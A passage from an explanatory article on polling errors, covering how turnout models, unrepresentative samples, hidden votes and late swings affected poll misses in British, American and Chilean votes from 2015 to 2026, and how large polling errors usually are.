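| Vote Labour | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Do not vote | 10 | 25 | 35 |

The Conservatives win by 54% to 46%. Suppose that every voter answers a poll and no non-voter does. The sample contains 40 old people and 25 young people, and the pollster sees that it has too few young people. Weighting each group to half of the sample counts each young respondent as 1.3 people and each old one as about 0.8. Labour then leads in the poll by 52.5% to 47.5%, an error of nearly 13 points on the margin, because the pollster has used young voters to stand in for young non-voters.

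Every respondent in this poll tells the truth and votes. Interviewing them again would reveal no changes of mind, and checking official records would reveal no false promises to vote. Even a perfect turnout model would not help, because it would give every respondent a voting probability of 1. This is why the Sturgis panel could find that turnout weights did not matter even if the miss was, in a wider sense, about turnout.

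A less extreme case still causes a large error. If half of the non-voters answered and the pollster identified all of them as non-voters, weighting by age would still reduce the Conservative lead from 7.7 points to 2.9. To avoid the error, the pollster has to estimate turnout by age correctly and weight the predicted voters to the age profile of those who vote.

Mellon and Prosser reached this view in stages. In July 2015 they estimated in *How did the pollsters get the British elections so very wrong* that weighting their online respondents by the probability of voting explained about a quarter of the gap between the Conservative lead in their pre-campaign survey and the result. In November, once the face-to-face survey was available, they gave more importance to unrepresentative samples in *Why the polls got it wrong*. Their final paper, *Missing nonvoters and misweighted samples* (2017),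 compares the online and face-to-face respondents and finds limited evidence for misreporting, late swing, one-sided "don't knows" or differential turnout.

The polling data fit their account. Sturgis and colleagues found that nearly all the polls had too many people who said they had voted in 2010, especially among 18- to 24-year-olds. But the British Election Study has over-represented voters since it began in the 1960s, so a shortage of non-voters cannot by itself explain why polls fail at some elections and not at others. Prosser and Mellon argue that the resulting error depends on which party is strong among groups with low turnout. In 2015 this was Labour, and in 2010 the same fault had inflated estimated support for the Liberal Democrats.

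### The American reports

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional association for US survey researchers, has examined the polls after each of the last three presidential elections. Its task forces include people who run polls for organisations such as CBS News, so they are less independent than the Sturgis panel.

#### 2016

In 2016 the national polls were fairly accurate, but state polls, especially in the Upper Midwest, underestimated support for Donald Trump. AAPOR found that many state polls included too many college graduates, who favoured Hillary Clinton, and did not correct for this. Only 18% of polls in Michigan and 27% in Wisconsin adjusted for education, according to WEIS Radio's *Polling autopsy shows little evidence of 'shy Trump' voters*.

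The committee could not fully separate hidden support for Trump from late decisions to vote for him. When Pew called its respondents back after the election, 11% had voted differently from what they had said, and more of the voters who revealed their choice only then had chosen Trump than Clinton. Courtney Kennedy, who chaired the committee, said in Campaigns & Elections' *AAPOR Report* that these voters had either changed their minds or "shaded their true feelings". Other tests for shy Trump voters found no evidence of them, so late decisions are the likelier explanation, though this is not proven.

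The finding on turnout was provisional because the best records were not yet available. Kennedy told HuffPost that turnout was probably one of the two or three sources of error. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2017) reported that turnout rose most in the counties where Barack Obama had done worst in 2012. Three analyses described by The New York Times matched polls to voter files and found that turnout was modestly better for Trump than the polls had predicted. In the newspaper's own polls, Clinton's supporters were more likely than Trump's to stay at home after saying they would vote, which could have moved other polls by a couple of points in her favour.

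#### 2020

Pollsters went into 2020 knowing they needed to adjust for education, and 92% of the state polls whose methods were public did so. The polls were still less accurate than in 2016. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that national polls in the last two weeks overstated Joe Biden's margin by an average of 3.9 points and state polls by 4.3. The Center for Politics observed that the task force mostly ruled out the problems of 2016 as causes.

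The task force found no sign that respondents were hiding support for Trump. Polls overstated Democratic support whether or not a human interviewer asked the questions. The error was also larger in races for senator and governor, where it averaged 6.0 points, than in the presidential race, where embarrassment about supporting Trump should have had the most effect. Late decisions could not explain the error either, since only 4% of respondents in the final state polls named neither candidate.

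The task force matched polls drawn from voter lists to official records and found that Trump's and Biden's supporters were equally likely to vote after saying they would, so turnout among respondents did not cause the polling error. The *Times* had seen a difference in 2016.

Clinton and colleagues concluded that at least part of the error came from people who did not answer the polls. They could not say whether too few Republicans had taken part or whether those who did were less loyal to Trump than those who did not. To make the reweighted polls match the 2020 result, they had to assume that Trump had done much better in 2016 than he really had. Weighting to past votes was therefore not enough to correct the error, as was also the case for the PP in Spain. New voters may also have contributed to the error, which the turnout check could not show because it covered only people who had answered.

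#### 2024

*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) examined 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. The average absolute error on the margin was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020, and polls overstated the Democrats by 2.7 points. The state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944.

Turnout contributed more clearly to polling error in 2024. Most pollsters assumed the electorate would be spread across the country as it had been in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Biden. Pasek and colleagues attribute "a moderate share" of the remaining error to this. Many polls also gave too little weight to people who had not voted in 2020 but did in 2024, a group that leaned Republican. Models trained on voting records tend to make this mistake because they give people with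 no recent vote a low probability of voting.

Firms that used several kinds of evidence to predict turnout, or assigned each respondent a probability of voting instead of classifying them as a voter or nonvoter, had somewhat smaller errors. This is weak evidence for those methods, because the same firms often weighted by party too, and the comparison covers only firms that answered the task force's questionnaire.

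The task force attributes the problems more to who was in the samples than to identifying people's preferences, and concealment is not among its main findings. It considered the most serious fault to be that Republicans in Republican-leaning counties were under-represented compared with their Democratic neighbours. In the polls for which firms had shared raw data, the unweighted interviews were on average 8.6 points too Democratic. Weighting by demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote to the weighting reduced it to 3.4.

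Post-election surveys showed less Hispanic support for Kamala Harris than pre-election polls had. The polls may have reached an unrepresentative group of Hispanic voters, or some voters may have decided late or not disclosed their support for Trump. Comparing group averages cannot distinguish these explanations.

### The British review of 2024

British pollsters did not hold a comparable inquiry into the July 2024 general election, although the error was large. According to The Independent, polls forecast a Labour lead of about 20 points and the actual lead was 10, but pollsters escaped scrutiny because they had predicted the right winner. The British Polling Council's *Polling Lessons from 2024* reports that the polls overstated Labour's share by more than at any election since 1979.

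The review consisted of a public event in May 2025 and a British Polling Council web page, *The 2024 General Election*, where firms published their own analyses. BMG Research began its analysis by saying it was delighted to be among the most accurate pollsters, and YouGov began by saying its model had been the most accurate on seats. The firms may be right, but an independent panel with every firm's data would be better placed to judge.

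According to the Council's summary, the causes remain unclear. It discusses age, education, ethnicity, people who would not name a party and falling response rates, and notes that pollsters were waiting for the British Election Study's random survey to learn more about non-response. It reaches no conclusion on turnout or hidden votes. Rosenbaum's *Where did the polls go wrong?* reports that individual firms blamed both, along with late swing, religion and age. Turnout fell by 7.5 points to 59.8%, according to the Hansard Society's *Britain Votes*, so a large turnout error was possible, but the fall does not show that there was one.

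### Comparing the causes

Prosser and Mellon's review compares the explanations for several of these misses, and for others that had no formal inquiry:

| Vote | Causes that Prosser and Mellon consider likely |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1970 | Late swing |
| Britain, 1992 | Some late swing, bad quotas, one-sided "don't knows" |
| Scottish independence referendum, 2014 | Some evidence of late swing |
| United States midterms, 2014 | Turnout models, late swing, one-sided "don't knows" |
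| Britain, 2015 | Unrepresentative samples |
| EU referendum, 2016 | Possibly herding (pollsters adjusting towards one another) |
| United States, state polls, 2016 | No weighting by education |

The review concludes that unrepresentative samples are by far the most common cause, that turnout models matter less often, and that there is little evidence of voters lying. The conclusion about lying is sound, but it covers only part of the hidden vote. The review groups people who hide a preference by saying "don't know" with people who had not decided. It notes that undecided voters moved towards one side in 1992, in 2014 and, in the United States, in 2016. Concealment may explain part of those movements, and the review does not rule this out.

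The inquiries also cover a biased sample of polling errors. British polls missed the margin between the two main parties by at least 5 points at nine elections between 1945 and 2017, but people usually speak of a polling failure only in 1970, 1992 and 2015, when the polls named the wrong winner. In all three, the polls were too favourable to Labour. The causes of errors in the other direction, or of errors that only exaggerated a landslide, have received much less attention, so the inquiries cannot show how often each cause occurs overall.

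### Why a hidden vote and a missing voter can look alike

Inquiries mainly rely on re-interviewing the same people, looking up whether they voted, and comparing the poll with a better survey taken after the election. The table shows what each check would show under five possible explanations for a poll that understated party A.

| Explanation | Re-interviews | Turnout records of the people polled | A better survey after the election |
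|---|---|---|---|
| A's voters decided late | Answers change | No problem | Close to the result |
| A's voters hid their choice, then admitted it | Answers change | No problem | Close to the result |
| A's voters hid their choice both times | Answers stay the same | No problem | Too low for A, if they hide it again |
| A's voters did not answer the poll | Answers stay the same | No problem | Close to the result, if it reaches them |
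| B's supporters promised to vote and stayed at home | Some admit it | No vote recorded | Close to the result, if they admit it |

Late deciders and shy voters produce the same evidence, so the 1992 and 2016 inquiries could not fully separate them. The Sturgis panel avoided this problem only because few people had changed their answers.

Pollsters cannot tell voters who hide their choice both before and after an election from voters who never answer, unless they have a better survey to check against. Britain had two such surveys in 2015, but the United States had no equally good check in 2020. The academic survey that mailed questionnaires after that election put Trump well below his actual share, even after correcting for people who had not replied. Trump voters could have produced that result either by refusing every survey or by answering falsely each time. The task force's case against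 concealment therefore depended on indirect evidence, mainly the larger errors in races without Trump.

Turnout records can also mislead pollsters. A hidden voter who claimed she would abstain will be recorded as having voted, so her case will look like an error in the turnout model. To classify her correctly, the pollster has to ask for her preference even though she says she won't vote, and ask again after the election.

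## Elections in which turnout models caused the miss

The British and American inquiries blamed unrepresentative samples more often than turnout models. Turnout models are a more likely cause of the misses in four other votes: two in Britain, one in Chile and the 2026 US midterms. They explain only a modest part of the first miss and possibly most of the last.

### The 2016 referendum on the European Union

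On 23 June 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union by 51.9% to 48.1%. The final polls put Remain on about 52% on average, with individual firms ranging from 49% (Opinium and TNS) to 55% (Populus), so the average error on the margin was about 8 points.

Turnout at the 2016 EU referendum was 72%, compared with 66% at the general election a year earlier, and about 2.9 million more people cast a valid vote. A model that takes its turnout rates from a general election gives these additional voters little weight. During the campaign, several polling firms responded to their failure in 2015 by changing how they handled turnout or undecided voters, and the changes generally favoured Remain. This effect was hard to foresee because the most regular voters include both graduates, who leaned towards Remain, and pensioners, who leaned towards Leave.

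In *Understanding the Leave vote* (2016), a study for the research institute NatCen, Swales found that about 60% of EU referendum voters who had not voted in the 2015 general election chose Leave. If these newcomers numbered only 2.9 million, the increase in votes cast since 2015, they made up 8.5% of referendum voters, and everyone else must have split about 51.1% to 48.9% for Leave. A poll that left them out but was otherwise accurate would have shown a Leave lead of 2.3 points instead of the actual 3.8. The true share of newcomers was higher, because some people who voted in 2015 stayed at home in 2016. If it was 15%, a poll that left them out would have understated Leave's lead by 2.9 points.

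The missing non-voters explain between a fifth and a third of an 8-point error for a pollster who ignored them completely, and less for most pollsters, who gave them some weight. Prosser and Mellon's review listed herding as the possible cause of this miss, and the people who answered the polls may also have been too favourable to Remain within each age and education group. The late adjustments made the forecasts worse, but without them most firms' polls would still have shown a close race or a Remain win.

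### Britain in 2017

After 2015 some British pollsters stopped trusting what respondents said about their own turnout. ICM and ComRes instead estimated each person's chance of voting from age and social class, using turnout patterns from the last election. Survation continued to rely mainly on respondents' stated intention to vote. Alongside its usual poll, YouGov ran a model that estimated the vote in every constituency from a very large number of interviews. The model used turnout rates by demographic group from the 2010 and 2015 British Election Studies.

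On 8 June 2017 the Conservatives beat Labour by about 2.5 points in Great Britain, the area that the polls cover.

| Final estimate | Main basis for turnout | Conservative lead | Error on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survation | Stated intention | 1 | −1.5 |
| YouGov's constituency model | Demographic turnout in 2010 and 2015 | 4 | +1.5 |
| ComRes | Age and social class | 10 | +7.5 |
| ICM | Age and social class | 12 | +9.5 |

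The other established firms had Conservative leads of between 5 and 13 points. ICM gave up its demographic model after the election.

An invented example shows how a turnout model can change a poll's result. Suppose 28% of adults are young and prefer Labour by 40 points, 27% are old and prefer the Conservatives by 40 points, and the remaining 45% are evenly split. If the three groups report turnout of 70%, 85% and 75%, the Conservatives lead by 1.8 points. If the pollster replaces those rates with 45%, 80% and 65%, the lead grows to 5.7 points, although no one's preference has changed. Adding social class to the model can widen the lead further, because poorer people vote less and leaned towards Labour.

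Four points is still much less than the 11-point gap between ICM and Survation, so some of that gap must have come from who was in each firm's sample and how the firm weighted it. YouGov's constituency model used demographic turnout rates and missed by 1.5 points, so it is hard to blame the use of such rates in itself. ICM and ComRes appear to have discounted the young and the poor too steeply, or to have applied the discount to samples that already contained too few Labour voters.

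The popular explanation for the polling miss in Britain's 2017 general election was a surge in turnout among young people. Newspapers repeated a claim that 72% of 18- to 24-year-olds had voted, for which nobody produced good evidence. Ipsos MORI estimated 54%, up from 38% in 2015. The British Election Study team then checked its face-to-face survey against the voting records and, in *Tremors but no youthquake* (2020), found no sign of a surge. Sturgis and Jennings replied that the study had interviewed too few young people to rule one out, and that other survey evidence pointed to a rise.

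The point about sample size is fair. With 150 young people surveyed at each election and turnout near 50%, chance alone could move the measured change by 11 points in either direction, so the survey could miss a real rise of 8 points, although it would probably detect one of 16. For pollsters, though, the accuracy of YouGov's model matters more than this argument. The model used the turnout pattern of 2010 and 2015, with no surge built in, and still came close to the result. A turnout model could therefore have underestimated Labour's vote in 2017 even if young people voted no more than usual.

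### Chile's compulsory plebiscite

On 4 September 2022, Chileans rejected a proposed new constitution by 61.9% to 38.1%. Voting had been voluntary since 2012, but it was compulsory for this plebiscite, and registration was automatic. About 86% of registered voters took part, compared with 56% in the presidential runoff the previous December.

The last polls came out two weeks before the vote, because Chilean law bans new ones after that. Every main pollster had "reject" ahead, but by too little. Cadem, the best-known firm, had 46% for rejection, 37% for approval and 17% undecided. Excluding the undecided, "reject" led by about 11 points, which was about 13 points smaller than the actual margin.

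About 4.5 million more people cast a valid vote than in the runoff, so at least 35% of the electorate were people whom a model based on that runoff would have expected to stay at home. Compare the two counts:

| | Presidential runoff, December 2021 | Plebiscite, September 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (Gabriel Boric; approve) | 4.62 million | 4.86 million | +0.24 million |
| Right (José Antonio Kast; reject) | 3.65 million | 7.88 million | +4.23 million |

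If everyone who voted in the runoff had turned out again and stayed on the same side, the table would imply that 95% of the newcomers voted to reject. That is hard to believe, because many of Boric's voters surely disliked the draft. If the newcomers rejected it by 70% to 30%, the runoff voters must have rejected it by about 57.5% to 42.5%. A vote-history model that dropped the newcomers would then have forecast a 15-point margin, almost 9 points too small.

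Official totals cannot show which mixture is right, and there are two other possible causes of Cadem's error. Undecided voters may have chosen rejection by a wide margin, and opinion may have shifted during the two weeks without polls. Chile is therefore a better example of a situation in which any turnout model would have failed than of a turnout model that failed. When the law changes who votes, a person's record of not voting is almost useless for predicting whether they will vote next time, and pollsters have no earlier election from which to learn that person's preferences.

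### The American midterms of 2026

According to Rothschild, Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin average had Democrats 8.9 points ahead in the final polls of the national House vote. On the day after the election, analysts expected them to win it by about 13 points. Even that would be the largest House victory in 50 years, according to *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026). By 13 November Morris had Democrats on track to win by about 14 points, and RealClearPolitics' *Republicans Are Lucky 2026 Wasn’t 2028* (2026), from 22 November, also puts the margin at nearly 14. The polls had therefore understated the Democratic lead by about 5 points.

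The forecast of who would win was fairly secure, since the main forecasting models and betting markets gave Democrats at least an 84% chance of taking the House, according to Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. Rothschild compares the size of the miss to that of 2020, when the polls understated Republicans, and finds it larger than the average errors of 2016 and 2024. Some commentators called it the worst general election polling performance ever. Morris and Nir (2026), in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, reject that description but accept that the polls missed.

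The error was much bigger in some states. Stevenson compared the final RealClearPolling averages with the count on the afternoon after the election:

| Race | Average lead in the polls | Leading margin in the count | Error on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat by 2.6 | Democrat by 12.1 | −9.5 |
| Texas, governor | Republican by 2.3 | Democrat by 7.1 | −9.4 |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat by 8.6 | Democrat by 18.0 | −9.4 |
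| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat by 11.0 | Democrat by 19.6 | −8.6 |
| Georgia, governor | Democrat by 0.3 | Democrat by 8.6 | −8.3 |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican by 2.6 | Democrat by 4.4 | −7.0 |
| Iowa, Senate | Tied | Democrat by 4.1 | −4.1 |
| Ohio, governor | Democrat by 4.5 | Democrat by 7.9 | −3.4 |

Stevenson was looking for the biggest misses, so the table overstates the typical miss, which was about 4 points in Pew's set of 27 races. Still, the six largest errors were all in the South, and the two Midwestern errors were less than half as large. A uniform national swing in the last few days would not produce that regional pattern. Something about the southern electorates, such as turnout among groups that vote irregularly, might explain it, but these averages are not enough to identify the cause.

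#### Sure voters and habitual voters

Morris argues that the pollsters' main error was misjudging who would vote. In Morris's own poll, the "definitely vote" group came within about a point of the national result, while the models that relied most on vote history were the least accurate.

A forecast can match a result by accident if errors in separate groups cancel out, so Morris also compared groups within the electorate with The Voter Poll, a survey of people who actually voted. Among those who had skipped the 2024 election, Democrats led by 70% to 22% in the pre-election poll's "definitely vote" group and by 71% to 25% among actual voters. The two surveys also agreed closely on people who had voted for Kamala Harris.

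A vote-history model gives the lowest turnout probabilities to people who skipped 2024, and that group favored Democrats by 46 points. If they were 5% of the 2026 electorate, everyone else favored Democrats by about 12.3 points, so a poll that left them out would understate the Democratic lead by 1.7 points. At 10%, everyone else favored Democrats by 10.4 points and the poll would understate the lead by 3.6. Leaving all of them out would reduce a 14-point lead to 9 only if they made up 13.5% of the electorate. Few models exclude them entirely, since most give people with no recent vote a low probability rather than zero. But the models also discount people who voted in 2024 and usually skip midterms, and Morris and Nir report that infrequent and new voters both strongly favored Democrats.

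Two years earlier the same mistake would have had the opposite effect. According to AlterNet, a Pew survey found that people who did not vote in 2024 had preferred Donald Trump to Harris by 44% to 40%. In Morris's polling before the midterms, non-voters preferred Democrats by 20 points. The margin among the people a strict model leaves out had moved 24 points toward Democrats, even if the model's rules stayed the same.

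#### One Maine poll, with and without the screen

Some pollsters published results for both registered and likely voters, which shows the effect of the turnout adjustment directly. The worst example in Garcia (2026), *The tortured pollsters department*, is a Marist poll of Maine from late October. Troy Jackson, a Democrat, faced Senator Susan Collins in the Senate race, and Hannah Pingree, also a Democrat, faced Bobby Charles in the race for governor.

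| | Registered voters | Likely voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate: Democratic lead | 9 | 2 | about 6 |
| Governor: Democratic lead | 11 | 0 | more than 17 |
| Error, Senate | about +3 | about −4 | |
| Error, governor | about −6 | about −17 | |

The likely-voter sample was 31% Democratic and 31% Republican. The likely-voter screen moved the Senate margin 7 points towards Collins and the governor's margin 11 points towards Charles, and made both forecasts less accurate. The shift fits the old pattern, in which likely voters were more Republican, although Morris had found the opposite by July.

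Turnout does not fully explain that poll's errors, however. Both races were on the same ballot and Marist asked the same people about both, so a wrong electorate should have produced roughly similar errors. Instead, the errors differed by 13 points among likely voters and by about 9 among registered voters. Among likely voters, 12% named neither candidate for governor, compared with 4% for the Senate, and that 12% may have gone mostly to Pingree. Better turnout weights would not have shown how these people would vote, whether they were undecided or hiding a choice.

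#### An electorate copied from 2024

A pollster can also get turnout wrong without any likely-voter screen, by making the sample match the last electorate. Garcia examined a YouGov poll of Texas in which the Democrat, James Talarico, led the Senate race by 50% to 44%. Among likely voters, 52% recalled voting for Trump in 2024 and 40% for Harris, a 12-point gap close to Trump's actual margin in Texas of about 14. Republicans also outnumbered Democrats in the sample by 15 points. But 55% of these likely voters disapproved of Trump's performance, as did 17% of those who had voted for him, and Garcia thought voters in that mood were unlikely to produce the same electorate as in 2024.

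The resulting error can be estimated from Morris's national figures. The "definitely vote" group had favoured Harris by 5.2 points, while the full sample matched Trump's 1.5-point win, a difference of 6.7 points. Adjusting that group to match the 2024 result would replace about 3.4 Harris voters in every 100 voters with Trump voters. Among registered voters, Morris found that 95% of Harris's voters and 9% of Trump's backed Democrats. Assuming that 2% of Harris's voters and 85% of Trump's backed Republicans, each replacement lowers the Democratic margin by 1.69 votes, for a total of a little under 6 points.

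That is about the size of the national miss. It would also lift Talarico's 6-point lead in the poll Garcia examined to nearly 12, and Talarico won by 12.1. The match is partly luck, because YouGov's last poll put the lead at 4. But it does show that a pollster could have asked everyone the right question, heard honest answers, and still missed by this much because of one assumption about who would turn out. In an October article that Rothschild cites, *The Washington Post* warned that a collapse in turnout among Trump's voters could make polls calibrated to 2024 underestimate Democrats.

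#### Non-response, recall and late movement

Morris and Nir discuss a rival theory in which the people who answered polls were less Democratic than voters of the same age, race and education. This can be true even though Keeter found Democratic supporters more willing to take surveys, because pollsters gave extra weight to the Republicans who did answer, and those may have been the more loyal ones. Trump voters who had grown unhappy with the party might also have avoided pollsters.

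If non-response caused a general polling failure, polls should have found too little switching from Trump to the Democrats. Morris's own poll found slightly more switching than The Voter Poll did, although the 2-point gap was within the margin of error. This counts against non-response, but Morris's poll was one of the more accurate ones, so the same comparison in a poll that missed by 5 points would be a stronger test.

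On 22 October, before the election, Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon that may be causing polls to underestimate* (2026) reported that, according to Morris, polls might be understating Democrats because some of Trump's 2024 voters now denied having voted for him. State Navigate had put this recall problem at 1 or 2 points.

Morris had looked for something similar in August and found nothing. In Strength In Numbers (2026), Morris scored each respondent by how someone of the same demographics and from the same place would have voted in 2024. If half-hearted Trump voters had stopped admitting their vote, those who still admitted it should have looked more like typical Trump supporters over time. But their average score fell by 0.4 points between May 2025 and August 2026, well within the margin of error. The test cannot detect lost enthusiasm among people who fit the profile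 of a Trump voter perfectly.

The accuracy of Morris's November figure is a stronger objection to the recall theory. That poll was weighted to the 2024 result among all adults, and the respondents most certain to vote still came within about a point of the outcome. Weighting to past vote did little harm when the pollster applied it to the whole population and then let answers to the turnout question change the mix of voters, and Morris and Nir defend the practice partly for that reason. Weighting the likely voters themselves to the last result can do far more harm.

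Weighting polls to past data probably made them slow to show change. When Morris tried a newer benchmark for party identification in July, the House margin moved by only about 2 points, although Pew's surveys showed the country moving about 4 points towards the Democrats in a year. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) attributes the small shift to the poll also being weighted to the 2024 vote.

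Opinion may also have moved late. InsiderAdvantage missed by 6.5 points in Kansas and 5.7 in Iowa, where it had finished polling by 22 October, but by 3.2 in Ohio and 4.1 in Alaska, where it polled in the final days. This pattern fits a late shift, but four races in four different states are weak evidence. AtlasIntel finished its last polls on 1 November, three days after YouGov, and found Democratic leads 2 to 6 points larger in all five states that both covered. A late shift could explain some of that gap, but so could differences between the firms' samples and turnout models. Texas is the best case for a late shift, because every firm in Stevenson's comparison that polled it in the last week was at least 5 points too low.

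Garcia also argues that pollsters were afraid of overstating Democrats again after underestimating Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Trump had sued the Iowa pollster Ann Selzer over a 2024 poll that had Harris ahead in a state he won by 13 points. This fear could have influenced which defensible turnout models and weights pollsters chose, and other reanalyses have shown that such choices can move a margin by several points. Garcia's evidence is circumstantial, but a shared fear would explain why so many independent firms erred on the same side.

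#### Which pollsters came closest

Stevenson compares five firms' final polls in six close Senate races, using vote counts as of 24 November. The grades are from VoteHub, an election data site.

| Pollster | Races compared | Average absolute error on the margin | VoteHub grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 6 | 2.1 | A |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.4 | B |
| YouGov | 5 | 4.0 | B |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.9 | A |
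| Emerson | 4 | 7.2 | B |

The gap between the first two firms is far too small to be meaningful over six races. The *Times*/Siena polls came within 0.6 points of the result in Ohio and 0.3 in both Maine and Kansas, but their samples of about 700 people gave a margin of error on the lead of around 9 points, so that accuracy was partly luck. The gap between the top and bottom firms is more informative, but the firms did not all poll the same races. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat.

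AtlasIntel also ranked the final national House polls and placed itself first. It compared its poll, which had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, with its own projection of a 13.8-point win. Tufts University, the *Times*/Siena, Change Research and RMG Research made up the rest of its top five. AtlasIntel was not an impartial judge of its own poll, but later counts also put the margin at nearly 14 points.

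The success of the *Times*/Siena polls complicates Morris's conclusion about vote history. In 2016 the newspaper gave its Florida interviews to other analysts, and the turnout estimate based on vote history was the closest to the newspaper's own. If the newspaper still uses a similar method, a model that includes vote history can do well in a year like 2026, and the problem is how heavily a pollster relies on it.

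### What Virginia had shown a year earlier

Polls of Virginia's election for governor on 4 November 2025 understated the winning margin of the Democrat, Abigail Spanberger. Polls also underestimated Jay Jones, the Democrat running for attorney general. RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* reports that no October poll had Jones ahead by more than 2 points, and most had the race tied or the Republican, Jason Miyares, ahead. Jones was leading by 6.6 points in the count.

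When polls of two races on one ballot miss in the same direction by similar amounts, a shared cause is more likely than a hidden vote for one candidate. Jones and Spanberger had very different campaigns, and voters had little reason to be equally shy about supporting both. Pollsters misjudging who would vote could explain the misses, and so could a late swing to their party. RealClearPolling thought a late swing most likely and pointed to the government shutdown then under way.

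The exit poll could help a forecaster choose between them. By State Navigate's figures, the people who voted in Virginia in 2025 had favoured Harris a year earlier by about 5.4 points more than the whole state had. Changing their minds late could not alter how people had voted in 2024, so that difference has to come from who turned out. Morris's "definitely vote" group in 2026 had favoured Harris by 6.7 points more than the country. Virginia was a recent example of an electorate almost that lopsided, for a forecaster who might otherwise have dismissed the group before the midterms as wishful thinking by excited Democrats.

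In New Jersey, which voted on the same day, the most accurate polls used the 2017 electorate as their template, according to the pollster Angela Kuefler, quoted by Newser. Those polls had Mikie Sherrill winning by 12 or 13 points, and she won by 13. The last midterm-style election under Trump was a better guide than the more recent ones under Joe Biden. AtlasIntel had Sherrill ahead by only one point, and its chief executive, Andrei Roman, partly blamed the firm's underestimate of Latino turnout. A year later AtlasIntel was among the most accurate firms in the country.

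More evidence came in 2026. Non-voters had swung to the Democrats by the time of Morris's spring polls, and by July likely voters were more Democratic than other adults. In October, Dimock warned that predicting who will vote is harder in lower-turnout midterms and that people tend to say what they aspire to do. Dimock did not say in which direction polls would err, but the other signs all pointed the same way. A forecaster could have checked them before the election by comparing each poll's likely voters with its registered voters and looking at how the likely voters had voted in 2024. If their 2024 vote was no better for Democrats than the actual result that year, the pollster was assuming that what had just happened in Virginia would not happen again.

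The size of the miss was much harder to predict. Polls understated Spanberger's lead by 5 points and Sherrill's by 10. In New York City's mayoral election on the same day, polls overstated Democratic nominee Zohran Mamdani's lead over Andrew Cuomo, according to a Sabato's Crystal Ball review reproduced by The Democratic Strategist (2025). This was probably because Mamdani's opponents united behind Cuomo at the end.

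## Whether past errors can correct the next forecast

Forecasters can use the usual size of past polling errors to decide how wide a range to put around the polls. The direction of those errors might also justify moving the forecast towards the side that the polls last underestimated. The evidence on size is very consistent across 75 years and dozens of countries. The evidence on direction is much thinner, and relying on it in November 2026 would have made the error larger.

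### How large the errors usually are

Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They compared each party's polling average with its share of the vote. In the last week of the campaign, for which they had polls from 220 elections, the typical gap was 2.1 points. It was also 2.1 points in both the 1940s and 1950s and the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 from 2000 onwards.

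This is surprising, because over the last twenty of those years the share of people who answer telephone polls fell from more than a third to less than a tenth. In the eleven countries with regular polling since 1977, the error shrank by about 0.8 points over 40 years. Jennings and Wlezien infer that pollsters adapted, mainly by weighting their samples.

The usual error depends on the kind of election and the size of the party:

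| Final-week polls | Average error on a party's share |
|---|---|
| Presidential elections | 2.7 points |
| Legislative elections | 1.8 |
| Legislative, proportional representation | 1.6 |
| Legislative, single-member districts | 2.3 |
| Legislative, parties with at least 20% of the vote | 2.3 |
| Legislative, smaller parties | 1.3 |

By this measure, the American polling error of 2026 was ordinary. The 5-point error on the national House margin is about 2.5 points on each party's share, which is close to the norm for a large party. The Spanish CIS's errors on the PSOE and the PP were far larger than the norm, even allowing for a single pollster usually being less accurate than an average of several.

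Errors also shrink as the vote approaches. The average error was close to 4 points between 150 and 200 days before the election, about 3 points at 50 days, and under 2 the day before. A forecast published in early summer therefore needs a range about twice as wide as one published the night before the election.

Random sampling explains less than half of the final error. In the 16 countries where Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, it alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8.

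### What polls of the same race get wrong together

Averaging polls cancels errors that differ from one poll to the next, but not errors that every pollster makes. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) separated the two kinds in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, using 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 American state elections between 1998 and 2014. For each poll, they measured the Republican's share of the two-party vote.

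For a poll with n respondents in a race where the Republican won a share v, their model is

poll result ~ Normal(p, σ²)

logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

σ² = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). α and β are the same for every poll of a race, so together they represent the shared bias, which can change with the time t left before the vote. The first part of σ² is ordinary sampling error, and τ² is any extra scatter of the polls around their shared bias.

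| | Senate | Governor | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical total error (root mean square) | 3.7 points | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Error expected from random sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Results inside the polls' 95% interval | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Average size of the shared bias | 2.1 points | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Across all the races, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the reported margins imply. A poll of 800 people that reports a margin of plus or minus 3.5 points on a candidate's share should therefore report about plus or minus 7.

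The shared bias limits how much averaging polls can reduce error. If the biases in Senate races follow a normal curve, a typical error of 3.7 points splits into about 2.6 points that all the polls share and 2.6 that belong to the individual poll. Averaging ten polls cuts the individual part to 0.8 points but doesn't reduce the shared part, so the typical error falls only to 2.8. If the polls erred independently, it would fall to 1.2.

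Polls of different races in the same state also tend to err in the same direction. The correlation between their biases was 0.50 for president and senator, 0.45 for governor and senator, and 0.39 for governor and president. In 2026 the pattern extended across the country. Morris found that Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If each race had been a separate coin toss, a result at least that lopsided in their favour would occur about once in 460 elections. The average miss was nearly the same for each office, at 3.3 points for the Senate and House districts and 3.2 for governors.

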